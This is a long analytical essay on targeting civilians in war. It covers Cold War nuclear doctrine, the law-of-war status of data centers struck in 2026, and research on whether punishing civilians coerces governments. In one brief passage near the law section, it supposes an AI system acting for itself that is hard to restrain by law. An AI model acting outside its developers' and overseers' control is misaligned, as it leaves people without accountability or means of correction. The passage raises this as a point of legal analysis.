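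Britain and France had too few weapons to disarm the Soviet Union, so they threatened cities. For much of the Cold War, Britain measured its force by the "Moscow criterion", the ability to destroy the Soviet capital without American help. Moscow had millions of inhabitants but was also the seat of the Soviet government, so the same missiles could threaten either the population or the state. In 1980 the British government described its deterrent as a threat to "key aspects of Soviet state power".

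French officials in the 1960s talked more openly about deaths. Charles de Gaulle argued that nobody would attack a country able to kill tens of millions of Russians, even if Russia could kill every French person many times over. French doctrine has since moved toward targeting leaders and the machinery of government. In 2020, President Macron described the threat as directed at an enemy's political, economic and military nerve centers.

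### "Population as such"

In January 1983, William Clark, Ronald Reagan's national security adviser, assured the American Catholic bishops that the United States did not target the Soviet civilian population as such. The bishops were writing a letter on the morality of nuclear war, and in it they replied that American plans reportedly included 60 military targets in Moscow alone.

Pentagon estimates from 1962 suggest that applying Clark's distinction and leaving cities off the target list would have reduced Soviet deaths in a surprise American attack by about a fifth. An attack on military and urban-industrial targets together would have killed 70 million Soviet citizens, while an attack on military targets alone, with weapons bursting at ground level, would have killed 55 million. Factories, headquarters and rail yards were in cities, and many airfields were close to them. Ground bursts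 also sent radioactive fallout far downwind. The SAC planners of 1956 knew about the fallout but chose ground bursts because they did more damage to runways and bunkers.

Planners did make some effort to spare people. The 1964 guidance gave early priority to nuclear control centers only if they lay outside major cities. Clark's claim may well have been true in a narrow sense, since an officer who aims at a factory doesn't need the people living nearby to die. But the claim fits assured destruction less well, because McNamara had made the death of a quarter of the population part of the definition of success. Whatever aiming points the planners chose, his threat was supposed to work because Soviet leaders would dread those deaths.

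Current American policy goes further than Clark did. The Pentagon's public account of its 2013 guidance rejected countervalue strategies, required plans to follow the law of war, and said that the United States would not intentionally target civilians. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review added that American policy was not to purposely threaten them either. The Pentagon's unclassified account of newer guidance, published in November 2024, was mainly about deterring Russia, China and North Korea at the same time and did not bring back threats against cities. The target lists remain secret, so outsiders cannot calculate how many people would die under a plan that follows these rules.

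### Half of industry, inside and outside cities

The number of people killed in an attack on industry depends heavily on where the factories are. In an invented example, a country has 100 million people and 200 equally important plants. An attacker destroys half of its industry by exploding one warhead over each of 100 plants. Each explosion kills half the people within an area of 100 square kilometers, and these areas don't overlap.

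If the plants are in cities with 5,000 people per square kilometer, each explosion hits an area with 500,000 people and kills 250,000 of them. In remote country with 20 people per square kilometer, the same area has only 2,000 residents, though a plant that needs workers might also have a company town of 20,000 beside it.

| Where the plants are | People in each area | Deaths from 100 warheads |
|---|---|---|
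| In cities, with human workers | 500,000 | 25 million |
| In cities, fully automated | 500,000 | 25 million |
| Remote, with company towns | 22,000 | 1.1 million |
| Remote, fully automated | 2,000 | 100,000 |

Moving the plants out of cities saves nearly everyone, while automating them in place saves nobody if the former workers still live nearby. Automation does make moving the plants easier, because the workers don't have to move with them. Fallout would narrow the difference in deaths between city and remote plants. If the attacker used ground bursts and each one killed another 20,000 people downwind, the death toll for remote automated plants would rise from 100,000 to 2.1 million.

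In the city case, 100 warheads destroy half of industry and kill a quarter of the population, so they meet the later Pentagon standard for both. An attacker could claim to have aimed only at industry and still cause those deaths. Against remote automated plants, the same attack kills one person in a thousand. To kill a quarter of the population as well, the attacker would need another 100 warheads for cities that contain no important industry, and the purpose of those warheads would clearly be to kill people.

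Whether owners would move their plants is uncertain. Existing buildings, ports and power lines are mostly near cities, and a company choosing a site in peacetime has little reason to plan for nuclear war.

### The same aims without human labor

Counterforce targeting would change least, because missiles, airfields and the computers that direct them would be targets whether or not people operated them. Anyone living nearby would still be in danger.

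If production no longer depended on human labor, the Joint Staff's 1964 yardstick would no longer make sense as a measure of lost production. An attacker could destroy a society by killing its entire urban population, and output might barely fall.

An attacker that wanted to prevent recovery would aim at electricity, chip factories, and the plants that build and repair robots. If a few sites made all the advanced chips or large transformers, a handful of weapons might be enough, much as with the concentrated Soviet war industries of the 1960s. But if robots could build more robots from common materials, almost any surviving plant might start a new economy, and the attacker would have to find them all.

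A faction that does not depend on human labor when a war starts could come to depend on it within the first hour if an attack destroyed its robot plants. It would then need people to rebuild, provided that anyone still knew how to do the work. An attacker planning for a long conflict might therefore see surviving engineers and electricians as a reserve workforce and want to kill them too. The danger would be greatest in the early years of automation, while many people still had the old skills.

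Deterrence would depend on what the other side's decision-makers value. If a ruler neither needed nor cared about the population, an enemy that followed the reasoning of PD-59 would threaten power stations, data centers and bunkers, and would have little reason to threaten the people.

A government that cares about its people would be in the opposite position. Automation would not make their deaths a smaller loss to it, and as its factories became easier to replace, its citizens might become the most valuable thing an enemy could threaten. By this logic, the people whose leaders care about them most would be the most exposed to nuclear threats.

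## What the law lets an attacker strike, 1977 to 2026

In 1977, the year General Brown said the United States no longer targeted population as such, a diplomatic conference in Geneva adopted Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which forbids such targeting. The treaty applies mainly to wars between states and was the first in force to define which objects an attacker may strike.

The law starts from *distinction*, the rule that attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives. Article 51 of Additional Protocol I (1977) forbids attacks on civilians and violence or threats meant primarily to terrorize them. It also forbids treating several separate military targets in a town as one large target, which is roughly how Bomber Command treated German cities. Britain, France and the United States have maintained that the Protocol's new rules do not cover nuclear weapons, so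 the treaty did not settle the arguments about the SIOP, the US nuclear war plan.

Article 52(2) sets a two-part test for a *military objective*. The object must "make an effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or disabling it must offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. A tank meets the first part by its nature, a mountain pass by its location, and a school by its use if soldiers move in. Purpose means how the enemy intends to use an object later. Suppose an army has been moving ammunition over a railway bridge, but floods have washed away the track on both sides and nobody can repair it before the war ends. The bridge fails the second part of the test because bombing it would gain the attacker nothing.

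Even when the target is lawful, the rule of *proportionality* forbids an attack expected to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. The Protocol gives no ratio, so officers have to judge each case. Attackers must also take *precautions*, such as verifying the target, choosing weapons and timing that spare civilians, and giving a warning where circumstances permit. Defenders must keep military objectives away from populated areas as far as they can.

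### Treaty and custom

More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, including Russia, Ukraine, China, Britain, France, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Turkey have not. The treaty applies only between states that have joined it, so it does not govern a war between Iran and the Emirates.

Customary law binds all states because it consists of rules that they generally follow and accept as law. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis from March 2026, treats distinction, the two-part test, proportionality and precautions as custom. The details are less settled. When an attacker is unsure whether a normally civilian object, such as a house or school, is helping the enemy's forces, Article 52(3) requires the attacker to presume that it is not. Until 2023, the Pentagon's Law of War Manual denied that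 custom included any such presumption. It now instructs commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless their information indicates otherwise.

### Why a munitions worker is a civilian

A woman who fills shells in a factory is a civilian, because the Protocol counts everyone as civilian except members of the armed forces and a few similar groups. An attacker may bomb the factory during her shift if the raid meets the other rules, but may not bomb her home to keep her from getting to work. Cherwell's dehousing plan would therefore have been unlawful under the Protocol, however much it cut production.

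If an attack on a factory kills a civilian worker, her death counts as incidental harm. Some lawyers would give it less weight because she knowingly took a job at a military target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets the law of war, does not accept that her death should count for less.

Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Hickey, Glick and colleagues (2026), in *In the Line of Fire*, set out the ICRC's three conditions for this:

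- The act is likely to harm a side's military operations or capacity, or to hurt protected people or objects.
- It causes that harm directly, either alone or as part of a coordinated operation.
- Its specific design is to help one side at the expense of another.

A civilian who makes shells is not taking a direct part in hostilities, because other people have to ship, load and fire them before they hurt anyone. Under guidance the ICRC published in 2009, a civilian who drives shells to a gun position at the front is taking a direct part, but one who drives them from the factory to a port is not. Some military lawyers think this definition is too narrow, since it generally protects a person who assembles roadside bombs in a workshop from attack.

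Software work is harder to classify. Hickey and colleagues warn that an enemy could claim that employees who refine AI models for identifying military targets are taking a direct part in hostilities. That claim seems stronger when employees adjust a model for tomorrow's raid, which looks a lot like loading a gun, than when they build a general model that an army later buys, which looks more like making shells.

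Civilians can also lose protection by passing on information. Ukraine's government runs a chatbot through which civilians report Russian troop movements, according to Swissinfo's *Blurring the lines*, and the ICRC has documented cases of civilians being shot or detained on suspicion of spying with their phones. Anyone with a phone can report troop movements, so automating factories would not remove this danger.

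### Oil, cash and cotton

Oil that fuels an enemy's tanks is a military objective under any reading of Article 52(2). If the enemy instead sells the oil abroad to pay for tanks, it is a *war-sustaining object*, meaning one that pays for or supports a war without being used in the fighting. The United States considers such objects lawful targets. Its officials read "military action" broadly enough to include an enemy's ability to sustain the war, and they cite the Union army's destruction of cotton in the American Civil War, because the Confederacy exported cotton to buy weapons.

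The United States acted on this view against Islamic State, the armed group that ruled much of Iraq and Syria in 2015. American aircraft bombed the group's oil business, and in November 2015 they destroyed 116 tanker trucks in eastern Syria after dropping leaflets to warn the drivers to run. In January 2016 they bombed a building in Mosul where the group kept cash. CNN reported that commanders had been willing to consider up to 50 civilian casualties in that raid, which suggests they placed a high value on a purely financial target.

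The ICRC and most scholars who have written on the question reject the American position. Most of the experts who drafted Harvard's manual on air and missile warfare thought the link between export earnings and military action was too remote. A study group of the International Law Association required a "proximate nexus" between the object and the fighting, which the Pentagon's manual expressly does not require. The critics' main worry is that the American reading has no obvious limit. Any business that pays taxes helps to fund a war, so most of an economy could become a lawful target.

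The law professor Ryan Goodman argued in 2016 that the American position had real support in law and state practice, at least for wars against armed groups. Some strikes on Islamic State would also have been lawful under the narrower reading, because the group burned some of the oil in its own vehicles and used cash to pay its fighters.

Governments still try to show a closer link when they can. In July 2026, Ukrainian drones hit two warehouses of the Russian online retailer Wildberries and killed eight employees. President Zelensky said the warehouses supplied drone components, according to *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, a legal explainer reposted by Formosa Deportiva. If he was right, the warehouses could qualify as military targets without counting Russia's revenue. Ukraine's attacks on Russian oil are harder to classify, because oil supplies the Russian army with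 fuel and also funds it.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. On 1 March (some accounts give 2 March), Iranian Shahed 136 drones hit two data centers in the Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. Another drone landed near a third center, in Bahrain, and damaged it. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) describes structural damage, power failures, and water damage from firefighting. People in the Emirates had trouble using banking and food-delivery apps.

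A second site in Bahrain was damaged in April, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). In September, Amazon announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or in one of its three Emirati zones. Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that most customers had by then resumed work elsewhere from backups or copies.

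Whether the centers contributed to military action depends on how those particular buildings were used. Amazon has a share of the Pentagon's main cloud contract, but that does not make every Amazon building a target. There is some reason to suspect military use, because AI that has to respond quickly works better on nearby computers, and American forces reportedly used Anthropic's Claude models against Iran, presumably on Amazon's cloud. But the Pentagon normally requires contractors to keep its data in the United States or on its own premises, and there is no public evidence that any country's forces used the centers that Iran struck.

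If they did, the contribution part of the test would be easy to meet. Under Just Security's analysis, storing military intelligence, planning operations or running military AI is enough, but storing park rangers' personnel records would not be.

The second part of the test is whether destroying the centers offered a definite advantage. If American forces were running targeting software there, losing it might have slowed their attacks. If they kept only copies of data also stored elsewhere, Iran would have gained little. That small gain would still count as definite under Just Security's analysis, but it would justify less civilian damage under the proportionality rule.

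Ioannis Kalpouzos, a legal scholar, told The Intercept that the legal status of Amazon's data center in Indiana depends on what it is doing when the bomb hits. The center helped to build Claude, but past military use alone would not make it a lawful target. It could become one if it were then training a model that the military uses in its operations.

Iranian state television's explanation of the strikes may have weakened Iran's legal case. In one translation, the aim was to "identify the role" of the centers in supporting enemy operations, but an attacker has to establish that role before it strikes. In The Intercept's version, the aim was to highlight the role, which would at least mean that Iran thought it already knew what the role was. Iran later claimed that American forces had used the centers for intelligence analysis and war simulations.

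Such a claim is difficult for any attacker to check. Buzatu (2026), in *Bombing Clouds*, points out that cloud companies move work between buildings and that outsiders cannot see where it goes. If the attacker cannot find out whether a building is being used for military work, it must treat the building as civilian. That rule protects the bank and hospital data inside, but it also gives some cover to an army that runs its own work there.

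Lawyers have reached different conclusions about the strikes. Moffet and Travers, in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, call them likely war crimes and stress the lack of public evidence that the centers had a military use. Just Security's analysis concludes that the strikes were unlawful if the centers had no present or planned military use, but that too little is public to say whether they did. This more cautious conclusion seems right, because Iran's decision has to be judged on what Iran knew at the time, and it may have had better intelligence than what is public. But Iran's public statements come nowhere near proving its case.

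### Civilian servers in a military building

A *dual-use object* serves both civilians and the military. Suppose the army rents two of a data center's 100 server halls, and hospitals, banks and shops rent the rest. Under the prevailing view, the army's use makes the entire building a military objective. Lawyers disagree about whether an attacker must still weigh damage to the other 98 halls as civilian harm.

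The United States and Israel hold that damage to the 98 civilian halls does not count as civilian damage, at least when an attacker cannot hit the military part without damaging the rest. Under this view, the attacker would have to weigh the lives of technicians and neighbors but could ignore the civilian servers. The ICRC holds that damage to the halls does count, so an attacker would also have to ask whether their loss would be excessive and whether it could disable the army's servers another way, such as with a cyberattack.

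Both sides would count patients who foreseeably died because a hospital lost its systems. An inconvenience, such as losing access to a bank account for a week, would count only if it caused physical harm, such as severe hunger. It is unsettled whether the data itself is an "object", so that erasing it counts as damage.

Moffet and Travers take a stricter view, arguing that bombing a shared data center may be indiscriminate, and therefore unlawful, because a bomb cannot hit only the military servers. Their argument holds only if each group of servers is a separate object, but most lawyers treat the whole building as a single object.

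An army can avoid the problem by not sharing buildings with civilians. South Korea built a separate data center for its armed forces, so a North Korean attack on it in 2017 did not affect civilian services. Israel has relied on commercial clouds because they offered computing power that its own centers lacked. Klonowska and Schmitt stress in *Data Centers at War* (2026) that peacetime decisions about where to put data centers and how to protect them may determine the risk to civilians once a war begins. In a July 2026 statement to governments, *Global Mechanism on ICTs*, the ICRC asked states to find practical ways to protect civilians when armed forces use civilian data centers.

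### The same rules in an automated economy

Automation would make many attacks easier to justify. A raid that would kill 2,000 workers at an aircraft plant might be disproportionate. If robots ran the plant and nobody lived nearby, the same raid would kill no one, so the proportionality rule would hardly limit it. The former workers would be much safer because they would no longer spend their days inside a target.

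But people would also depend more on machines that might qualify as targets. If one data center runs a city's water pumps, food deliveries and air defenses, an attacker can claim a military reason to destroy it. When bombs hit a waterworks in 1943, people who knew the system could often repair it or carry water by hand. A city that had automated those jobs decades earlier might have few people left who could do them. Deaths resulting from the strike would count under the proportionality rule only if the attacker could foresee them. The Protocol also gives special protection to food, water supplies and other things civilians need to survive. Moffet and Travers suggest this protection could extend to the software that manages them, though states have not agreed to that.

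A plant whose general-purpose robots make tractors today might make attack drones tomorrow after a software update. That capacity alone doesn't make the plant a target, because "purpose" refers to what the enemy intends, and under Just Security's analysis an attacker must be nearly certain of the future military use. If capacity were enough, almost every robot in the country would be a target. But an attacker that waited for the update might find the drones already in the air, so commanders would be under pressure to interpret the rule loosely.

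The dispute over war-sustaining objects would matter much more if data centers and robots earned most of a country's income, because they would then be as important to its economy as cotton was to the Confederacy's. On the American reading, an enemy could claim a right to destroy nearly all of them, including machines that never worked for the army, while the ICRC's reading would allow it to strike only those that served military operations.

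### Combatants, owners and voters

In law, combatants are people, mainly the members of a state's armed forces. A combat robot is a weapon, so an enemy may destroy it on sight, but it is not a combatant. A state with a fully automated army might have almost no combatants.

An officer in uniform would remain a combatant even if an AI system wrote every plan. Civilians who give the system orders are harder to classify. A minister who chooses tonight's targets is taking a direct part in hostilities. She may not be if she told the system a year ago to win the war and has left every decision to it since, because the ICRC's test requires a direct link between her act and the harm. An enemy would reply that she still heads the chain of command, and many military lawyers already consider a head of state who commands the armed forces a lawful target. No treaty settles which argument applies when software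 makes up the rest of the chain of command.

People do not become lawful targets by owning, voting for or benefiting from a military force. A shareholder in a drone company, a voter who backed the war and a pensioner who lives on taxes from arms exports are all civilians, and none of them directly causes the harm that the drones do. Osama bin Laden argued in 2002 that American civilians were fair targets because they chose their government and paid its taxes. That argument is wrong under the law of war. Even the American position on war-sustaining objects covers only property, so it would allow an attack on cotton that funds a war but not on the person who grows it.

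A data center that helps American forces may be a lawful target, but the people who financed it are not. Iran has made threats that blur this distinction. In October 2026, according to EnterpriseAM, the speaker of its parliament warned governments, funds and firms in the Gulf to give "no finance, equity, land, and energy" to AI companies that aid attacks on Iran.

### When a faction ignores the rules

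The law of war relies on people at almost every stage, since people learn the rules, check the targets, and stand trial if they commit war crimes. The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026) argues that commanders remain responsible when they use AI. But commanders' review of the AI's output can become a formality. Buzatu cites reports that American forces used AI to help strike about 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours, and calculates that reviewing half of those targets for 15 to 30 minutes each would take 125 to 250 hours of work. If AI made all the decisions, prosecutors could still charge the people who deployed it, but they would have to prove what those people knew it would do.

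No court is likely to rule on the strikes in the Gulf soon. Iran, the United States, Israel, the Emirates and Bahrain are not members of the International Criminal Court. The strikes have not discouraged similar attacks either. American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centers in Tehran on 5 March, and Russia and Ukraine have also attacked data centers, as *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) discusses. On 2 March, the American defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly complained of "stupid rules of engagement".

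States have often enforced the rules by retaliating. In July, Iran claimed to have destroyed an Amazon site in Bahrain with cruise missiles in return for an American strike on an unfinished nuclear power plant. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent confirmation. The Protocol forbids retaliation against civilians and civilian objects, but Britain reserved a limited right to retaliate when it joined, and whether customary law also forbids such retaliation is disputed. Retaliating against civilians also punishes people who did not break the rules.

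Foreign suppliers can also apply pressure. While the United States was arming Ukraine, American officials spoke to the Ukrainian government about its attacks on critical infrastructure. A faction whose robots made all its weapons from local materials would not face pressure from arms suppliers.

An AI system acting for itself would be harder still to restrain by law. Armed groups do not sign the Geneva Conventions either, but the law binds them, and courts can imprison their members. Nobody has worked out whether an AI system could be a party to a war, and it could not be imprisoned, so its compliance would depend heavily on whether its developers had trained it to follow the rules.

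## Whether hurting civilians makes governments concede: studies since 1996

A faction that ignores the law may still leave civilians alone if it expects to gain nothing by attacking them. Since the 1990s, political scientists have compared large numbers of bombing campaigns, wars and terrorist groups to find out whether attacking civilians works. Most have concluded that it seldom makes a government concede. They know much less about threats that succeeded without an attack.

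### When a threat to civilians works

*Punishment* is coercion by hurting the enemy until conceding seems better than holding out. It works if the probability of further harm, multiplied by how much that harm matters to the person deciding, exceeds the value of what the attacker demands.

Suppose an attacker demands a province that a ruler values at 100 points, and threatens air raids that would kill 40,000 people. The ruler counts every thousand deaths as a loss of 4 points, so he would lose 160 points from the raids. If he thinks the raids have a 50 percent chance of happening, his expected loss is 80 points, so he keeps the province. If he thinks the chance is 75 percent, his expected loss is 120 points, so he gives it up.

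Only future harm gives the ruler a reason to concede. If the attacker has already killed 20,000 of the 40,000 people it can kill, conceding can save only the other 20,000. Even at 75 percent, that is worth just 60 points, so he holds out. Carrying out a threat therefore weakens it, unless the first raids persuade the ruler that much worse could follow.

The ruler must also believe that conceding will stop the raids. If he expects a 75 percent chance of raids if he refuses and a 30 percent chance if he concedes, conceding lowers the risk by only 45 percentage points. That reduction is worth 72 points, too little to make him concede.

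*Denial* is coercion by making the enemy's military plan fail, which reduces what the ruler can gain by holding out. If he has only a 40 percent chance of keeping the province by fighting, he gives up 40 points instead of 100 by conceding. He was willing to accept a 50 percent chance of raids before, but that same chance is now enough to make him concede.

### How civilian deaths affect a ruler

The 4 points per thousand deaths can come from three sources. One is lost production, because some of the dead made shells or grew food. Another is political pressure, since frightened survivors may vote against the ruler, strike or support a coup. The third is direct concern: the ruler may mind people dying even if their deaths don't otherwise affect him. In the example, lost production might account for 2 points and the other two sources for 1 point each.

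None of these channels is reliable. Spare labor can make up for lost workers, as it did in wartime Germany. Bombed people may be angrier with the attacker than with their own government, or too frightened of the police to protest. A leader who cares about the victims may want revenge, or feel that giving in would make their deaths pointless.

### Pape's case for denial

Much of the later debate responds to *Bombing to Win* (1996), by the American political scientist Robert Pape. He argued that, at least in conventional wars, governments concede when they can no longer get what they want by fighting. He rejected the common view that coercion depends on threatening civilians.

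He covered strategic air campaigns from the First World War to the 1991 Gulf War, which he later counted as 40 cases, and examined Germany, Japan, Korea, Vietnam and Iraq in detail. In each case he asked whether military pressure had made the target accept the attacker's demands and, if so, how much of that pressure had come from bombing.

His best comparison comes from Vietnam. American bombing from 1965 to 1968 failed to make North Vietnam end its insurgency in the South. In 1972, similar bombing helped make it negotiate and halt its operations for several years. Punishment cannot easily explain the difference, because the 1972 raids killed fewer civilians and did less economic damage. Nor can American determination, which had probably fallen. But by 1972 North Vietnam had switched from guerrilla warfare to a conventional invasion, which aircraft and the South Vietnamese army could stop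 together.

The comparison is imperfect because American demands had also changed. The agreement of January 1973 let North Vietnamese troops stay in the South, so North Vietnam had less to give up than in 1965. Denial might still explain most of the result, but smaller concessions are easier to extract by any method.

Pape also argued that targets of coercion endure so much because the coercer usually wants something they already hold, often part of their homeland. Homeland matters more to the people living there than to an outsider, so they will normally accept greater losses to keep it than the attacker will accept to take it.

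### Kosovo and Japan

In *Hammer and Anvil* (2022), Pape still regarded Kosovo as the only case in a century in which punishing civilians may have worked. In 1999 NATO bombed Serbia for 78 days, killing about 500 civilians and damaging the economy, before President Slobodan Milosevic surrendered control of Kosovo. Pape thinks Milosevic more likely gave in because he feared an invasion. NATO had widened supply roads in Albania and put more than 35,000 combat troops on Kosovo's borders.

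Stephen Hosmer, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, argued in 2001 that Milosevic conceded in 1999 because he expected much heavier bombing of Serbia's infrastructure and feared that public hardship would threaten his rule. If Hosmer was right, punishment worked through political pressure. Milosevic had reason to worry about the public, because he lost an election in 2000 and protesters drove him out when he tried to stay in office.

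Japan's surrender in 1945 is harder for Pape to explain. He attributes it mainly to the naval blockade and the Soviet attack on Manchuria, which helped convince Japanese leaders that they could not defend their homeland. But the United States destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August, and on 9 August the Soviet Union attacked and an American bomber destroyed Nagasaki. Because these events happened within four days, historians still disagree about which mattered most.

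The atomic bombs also suggest a limit to the statistical evidence. In most of the cases scholars have counted, attackers used conventional weapons and killed a small share of the population. Even if punishment failed in nearly all of those cases, it could still work when an attacker can credibly threaten to destroy every city in a country.

### Larger counts

Horowitz and Reiter (2001), in *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?*, collected attempts at coercion by air power from 1917 to 1999 and used a statistical model to separate the effects of several factors. The Dish's *How Effective Is Air Power?* (2013) quotes their totals as 19 successes in 53 cases. This 36 percent success rate covers all coercion from the air, including attacks on armies, so it does not measure how often hurting civilians works.

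Their model comes closer to measuring that. Coercion succeeded more often when the target's armed forces were vulnerable to air attack, but the vulnerability of its civilians made no difference. Success was less likely when the attacker demanded a change of leadership, as one would expect when the people deciding whether to concede would lose their jobs.

Democracies were no easier to coerce than other states. If political pressure strongly influenced whether governments concede, those that face elections should have conceded more often. Perhaps voters rally behind a government under attack, or perhaps dictators worry about unrest almost as much as elected leaders do. The 53 cases may also be too few to reveal a modest difference.

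Critics have objected that real air campaigns do not fit neatly into Pape's categories. According to an article in War on the Rocks, an online defense magazine, they found his division into punishment, denial and other types too mechanistic. A raid on a power station can cut power to homes and stop an arms factory at the same time. If the government then concedes, a researcher has to decide which effect persuaded it, and much of Pape's result depends on such decisions.

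Alexander Downes and Kathryn McNabb Cochran seemed to reach the opposite conclusion in a 2010 study of wars between states, finding that states that attacked civilians were more likely to win. But nearly all of those victories were more than 80 years old, according to Air University Press's review of *Rethinking Violence*, the book in which the study appeared. Israel's siege of Beirut in 1982 was an exception.

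A state can win by killing civilians without making anyone concede. An army might starve out a besieged city or drive the inhabitants from land it wants to keep. Downes and Cochran therefore also analyzed coercive violence separately from violence meant to eliminate a population. The effect of the killing is also hard to isolate, because an army strong enough to surround an enemy's capital might well have won without attacking civilians.

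### Terrorist groups

Most terrorist groups are too weak to defeat an army, so they rely more on punishment than states do. Abrahms (2006), in *Why Terrorism Does Not Work*, examined the 28 groups that the US State Department had listed as foreign terrorist organizations since 2001. Together they had 42 policy aims, such as expelling foreign troops or creating a new state, and achieved three (7 percent). Hezbollah drove out foreign peacekeepers and later drove Israeli forces from southern Lebanon, and the Tamil Tigers won control of part of Sri Lanka.

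All three successes went to groups that attacked military and diplomatic targets more often than civilian ones. Sorting the aims in Max Abrahms's list by each group's main target gives this result:

| Main target | Aims | Achieved fully or partly | Limited success | No success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military and diplomatic | 14 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Civilian | 28 | 0 | 3 | 25 |

If the choice of target made no difference, all three successes would land in the top row about 3 percent of the time. But two of them belong to Hezbollah, so the three are hardly independent. Abrahms also credited three groups in the bottom row, al-Qaida, Hamas and Islamic Jihad, with one limited success each.

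Abrahms argues that these attacks failed because governments took the killing of civilians as a sign that the group wanted to destroy their society, even when it demanded only a change of policy. They saw little point in conceding because they expected the attacks to continue either way. Abrahms finds this reaction in Russia after the apartment bombings of 1999, in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and in Israel during the first Palestinian uprising.

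Groups able to attack soldiers may be stronger to begin with, so Abrahms (2012) tried to hold constant the groups' aims, their fighting ability and the strength of the target country when comparing 125 campaigns. Attacks on civilians still produced concessions less often than attacks on military targets.

The 2006 sample also leaves out groups that had won and stopped fighting before 2001. One is the Algerian National Liberation Front, which bombed cafés as well as ambushing soldiers before Algeria became independent in 1962. Most of its war was a guerrilla campaign, so its success may not contradict Abrahms.

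Pape considers terrorism more effective than bombing. He linked six of eleven suicide attack campaigns between 1980 and 2003 to significant policy changes by the target government. Abrahms replies that ten of the eleven campaigns were against just three countries (Israel, Sri Lanka and Turkey) and that Pape counted small or temporary gains as victories. The release of one prisoner, for instance, counted as a success for Hamas.

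Spain in 2004 is harder to reconcile with Abrahms's argument. Bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 190 people three days before an election. The governing party lost, and the new government withdrew Spanish troops from Iraq. The winning party had promised the withdrawal before the bombing, so the attackers may have changed who won without changing any party's policy. Many voters were also angry that the government had blamed Basque separatists for the attack.

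### Villages in Chechnya and Vietnam

In an insurgency, violence against civilians is often meant to change what villagers do. An army may want villagers to stop feeding rebels or to start reporting them. Researchers can compare many villages within one war, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of an attack.

Jason Lyall's 2009 study matched Chechen villages that Russian artillery shelled between 2000 and 2005 with similar villages that it did not shell. Much of the fire was close to random, and some of the gunners were drunk, so the shelled villages were not just the ones with more rebels. Insurgent attacks fell by 24 percent in the shelled villages relative to the others, which is evidence against the common belief that indiscriminate violence creates more rebels.

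The evidence from Vietnam supports the usual belief. In a 2011 study, Matthew Kocher, Thomas Pepinsky and Stathis Kalyvas used American records of who controlled each hamlet in South Vietnam in 1969 and found that bombing shifted control toward the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents. They used several statistical methods to account for American aircraft tending to bomb places where the insurgents were already strong.

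Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubín published a neater solution to that problem in 2018. During the Vietnam War, American computers turned answers to 169 questions about each hamlet into a security score, then rounded it to a letter grade. The grades went to officers who planned air strikes. Two hamlets with almost identical scores could therefore get different grades, and the one with the lower grade received more bombs. Dell and Querubín found that the extra bombing increased Viet Cong activity and weakened local government.

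Results also differ between more recent wars. In *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq*, Condra, Felter and colleagues (2010) found that insurgents in Afghanistan gained from civilian deaths caused by international forces, but found no similar reaction in Iraq. In *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing*, however, Shaver and Shapiro (2016) found in declassified records that Iraqi civilians gave coalition forces fewer tips after government forces killed civilians and more after insurgents did.

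Chechnya may have differed from Vietnam because Chechen rebels could offer villagers less protection, or because Russia depended less on villagers' goodwill. In a similar theory, Zhukov (2026) argues in *One-Sided Violence in Two-Sided Wars* that one side will keep attacking civilians while its rival holds back if its violence is selective enough to make people comply, or if it believes it can survive without their cooperation. Foreign backing or money from natural resources can lead it to believe this.

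### Threats that leave no bombing to count

In March 1939, Hermann Göring threatened to bomb Prague unless the Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, accepted German occupation. Hácha signed, and Germany did not bomb the city. He also knew that his army could not win, because Czechoslovakia had already lost its border fortifications. The threat to civilians probably helped persuade him, but a study that starts from a list of bombing campaigns would leave this case out.

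The bias could be large. Suppose leaders threaten to bomb the cities of 100 governments, and 60 give in at once. The attackers bomb the other 40, and 4 of those concede. A researcher who counts only the bombing campaigns will find that punishment works 10 percent of the time, although 64 of the 100 governments conceded. The governments that refused at first were the ones with the most to lose by conceding or the least fear of bombs.

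Horowitz and Reiter define coercion as a threat to inflict pain, which should let them count some threats that worked without bombing. But private threats leave few records, and a government may give way before anyone threatens it, so some successes go uncounted. Some failures are also missing, such as a bluff that the other side ignored and the attacker quietly dropped. Nobody knows whether the missing cases are mostly successes or failures.

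A state that could win quickly by destroying the enemy's army has less reason to bomb enemy cities, so punishment may fail often partly because leaders save it for wars that are already going badly. The existing studies are therefore better evidence on whether an attacker should keep bombing a government that has refused to concede than on whether threatening it was a mistake.

### Russia's strikes on Ukraine

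Russia has hit Ukrainian cities since its full-scale invasion in February 2022. It began a sustained campaign against the power grid on 10 October 2022 and has resumed heavy strikes each winter since. In October 2022, Pape predicted in *Foreign Affairs* that the bombing would fail. The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology, a Ukrainian polling organization, found soon afterwards that 86 percent of Ukrainians wanted to keep fighting even if Russia went on shelling their cities.

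Support for compromise has grown since then. The share of Ukrainians who opposed giving up any territory fell from 87 percent in September 2022 to about half in December 2024, according to the same institute. Blackouts may have contributed, but over the same period a Ukrainian counteroffensive failed, casualties mounted and American support became less certain, so denial could explain the shift at least as well. The polls also left out people in occupied areas and most of those who had fled abroad.

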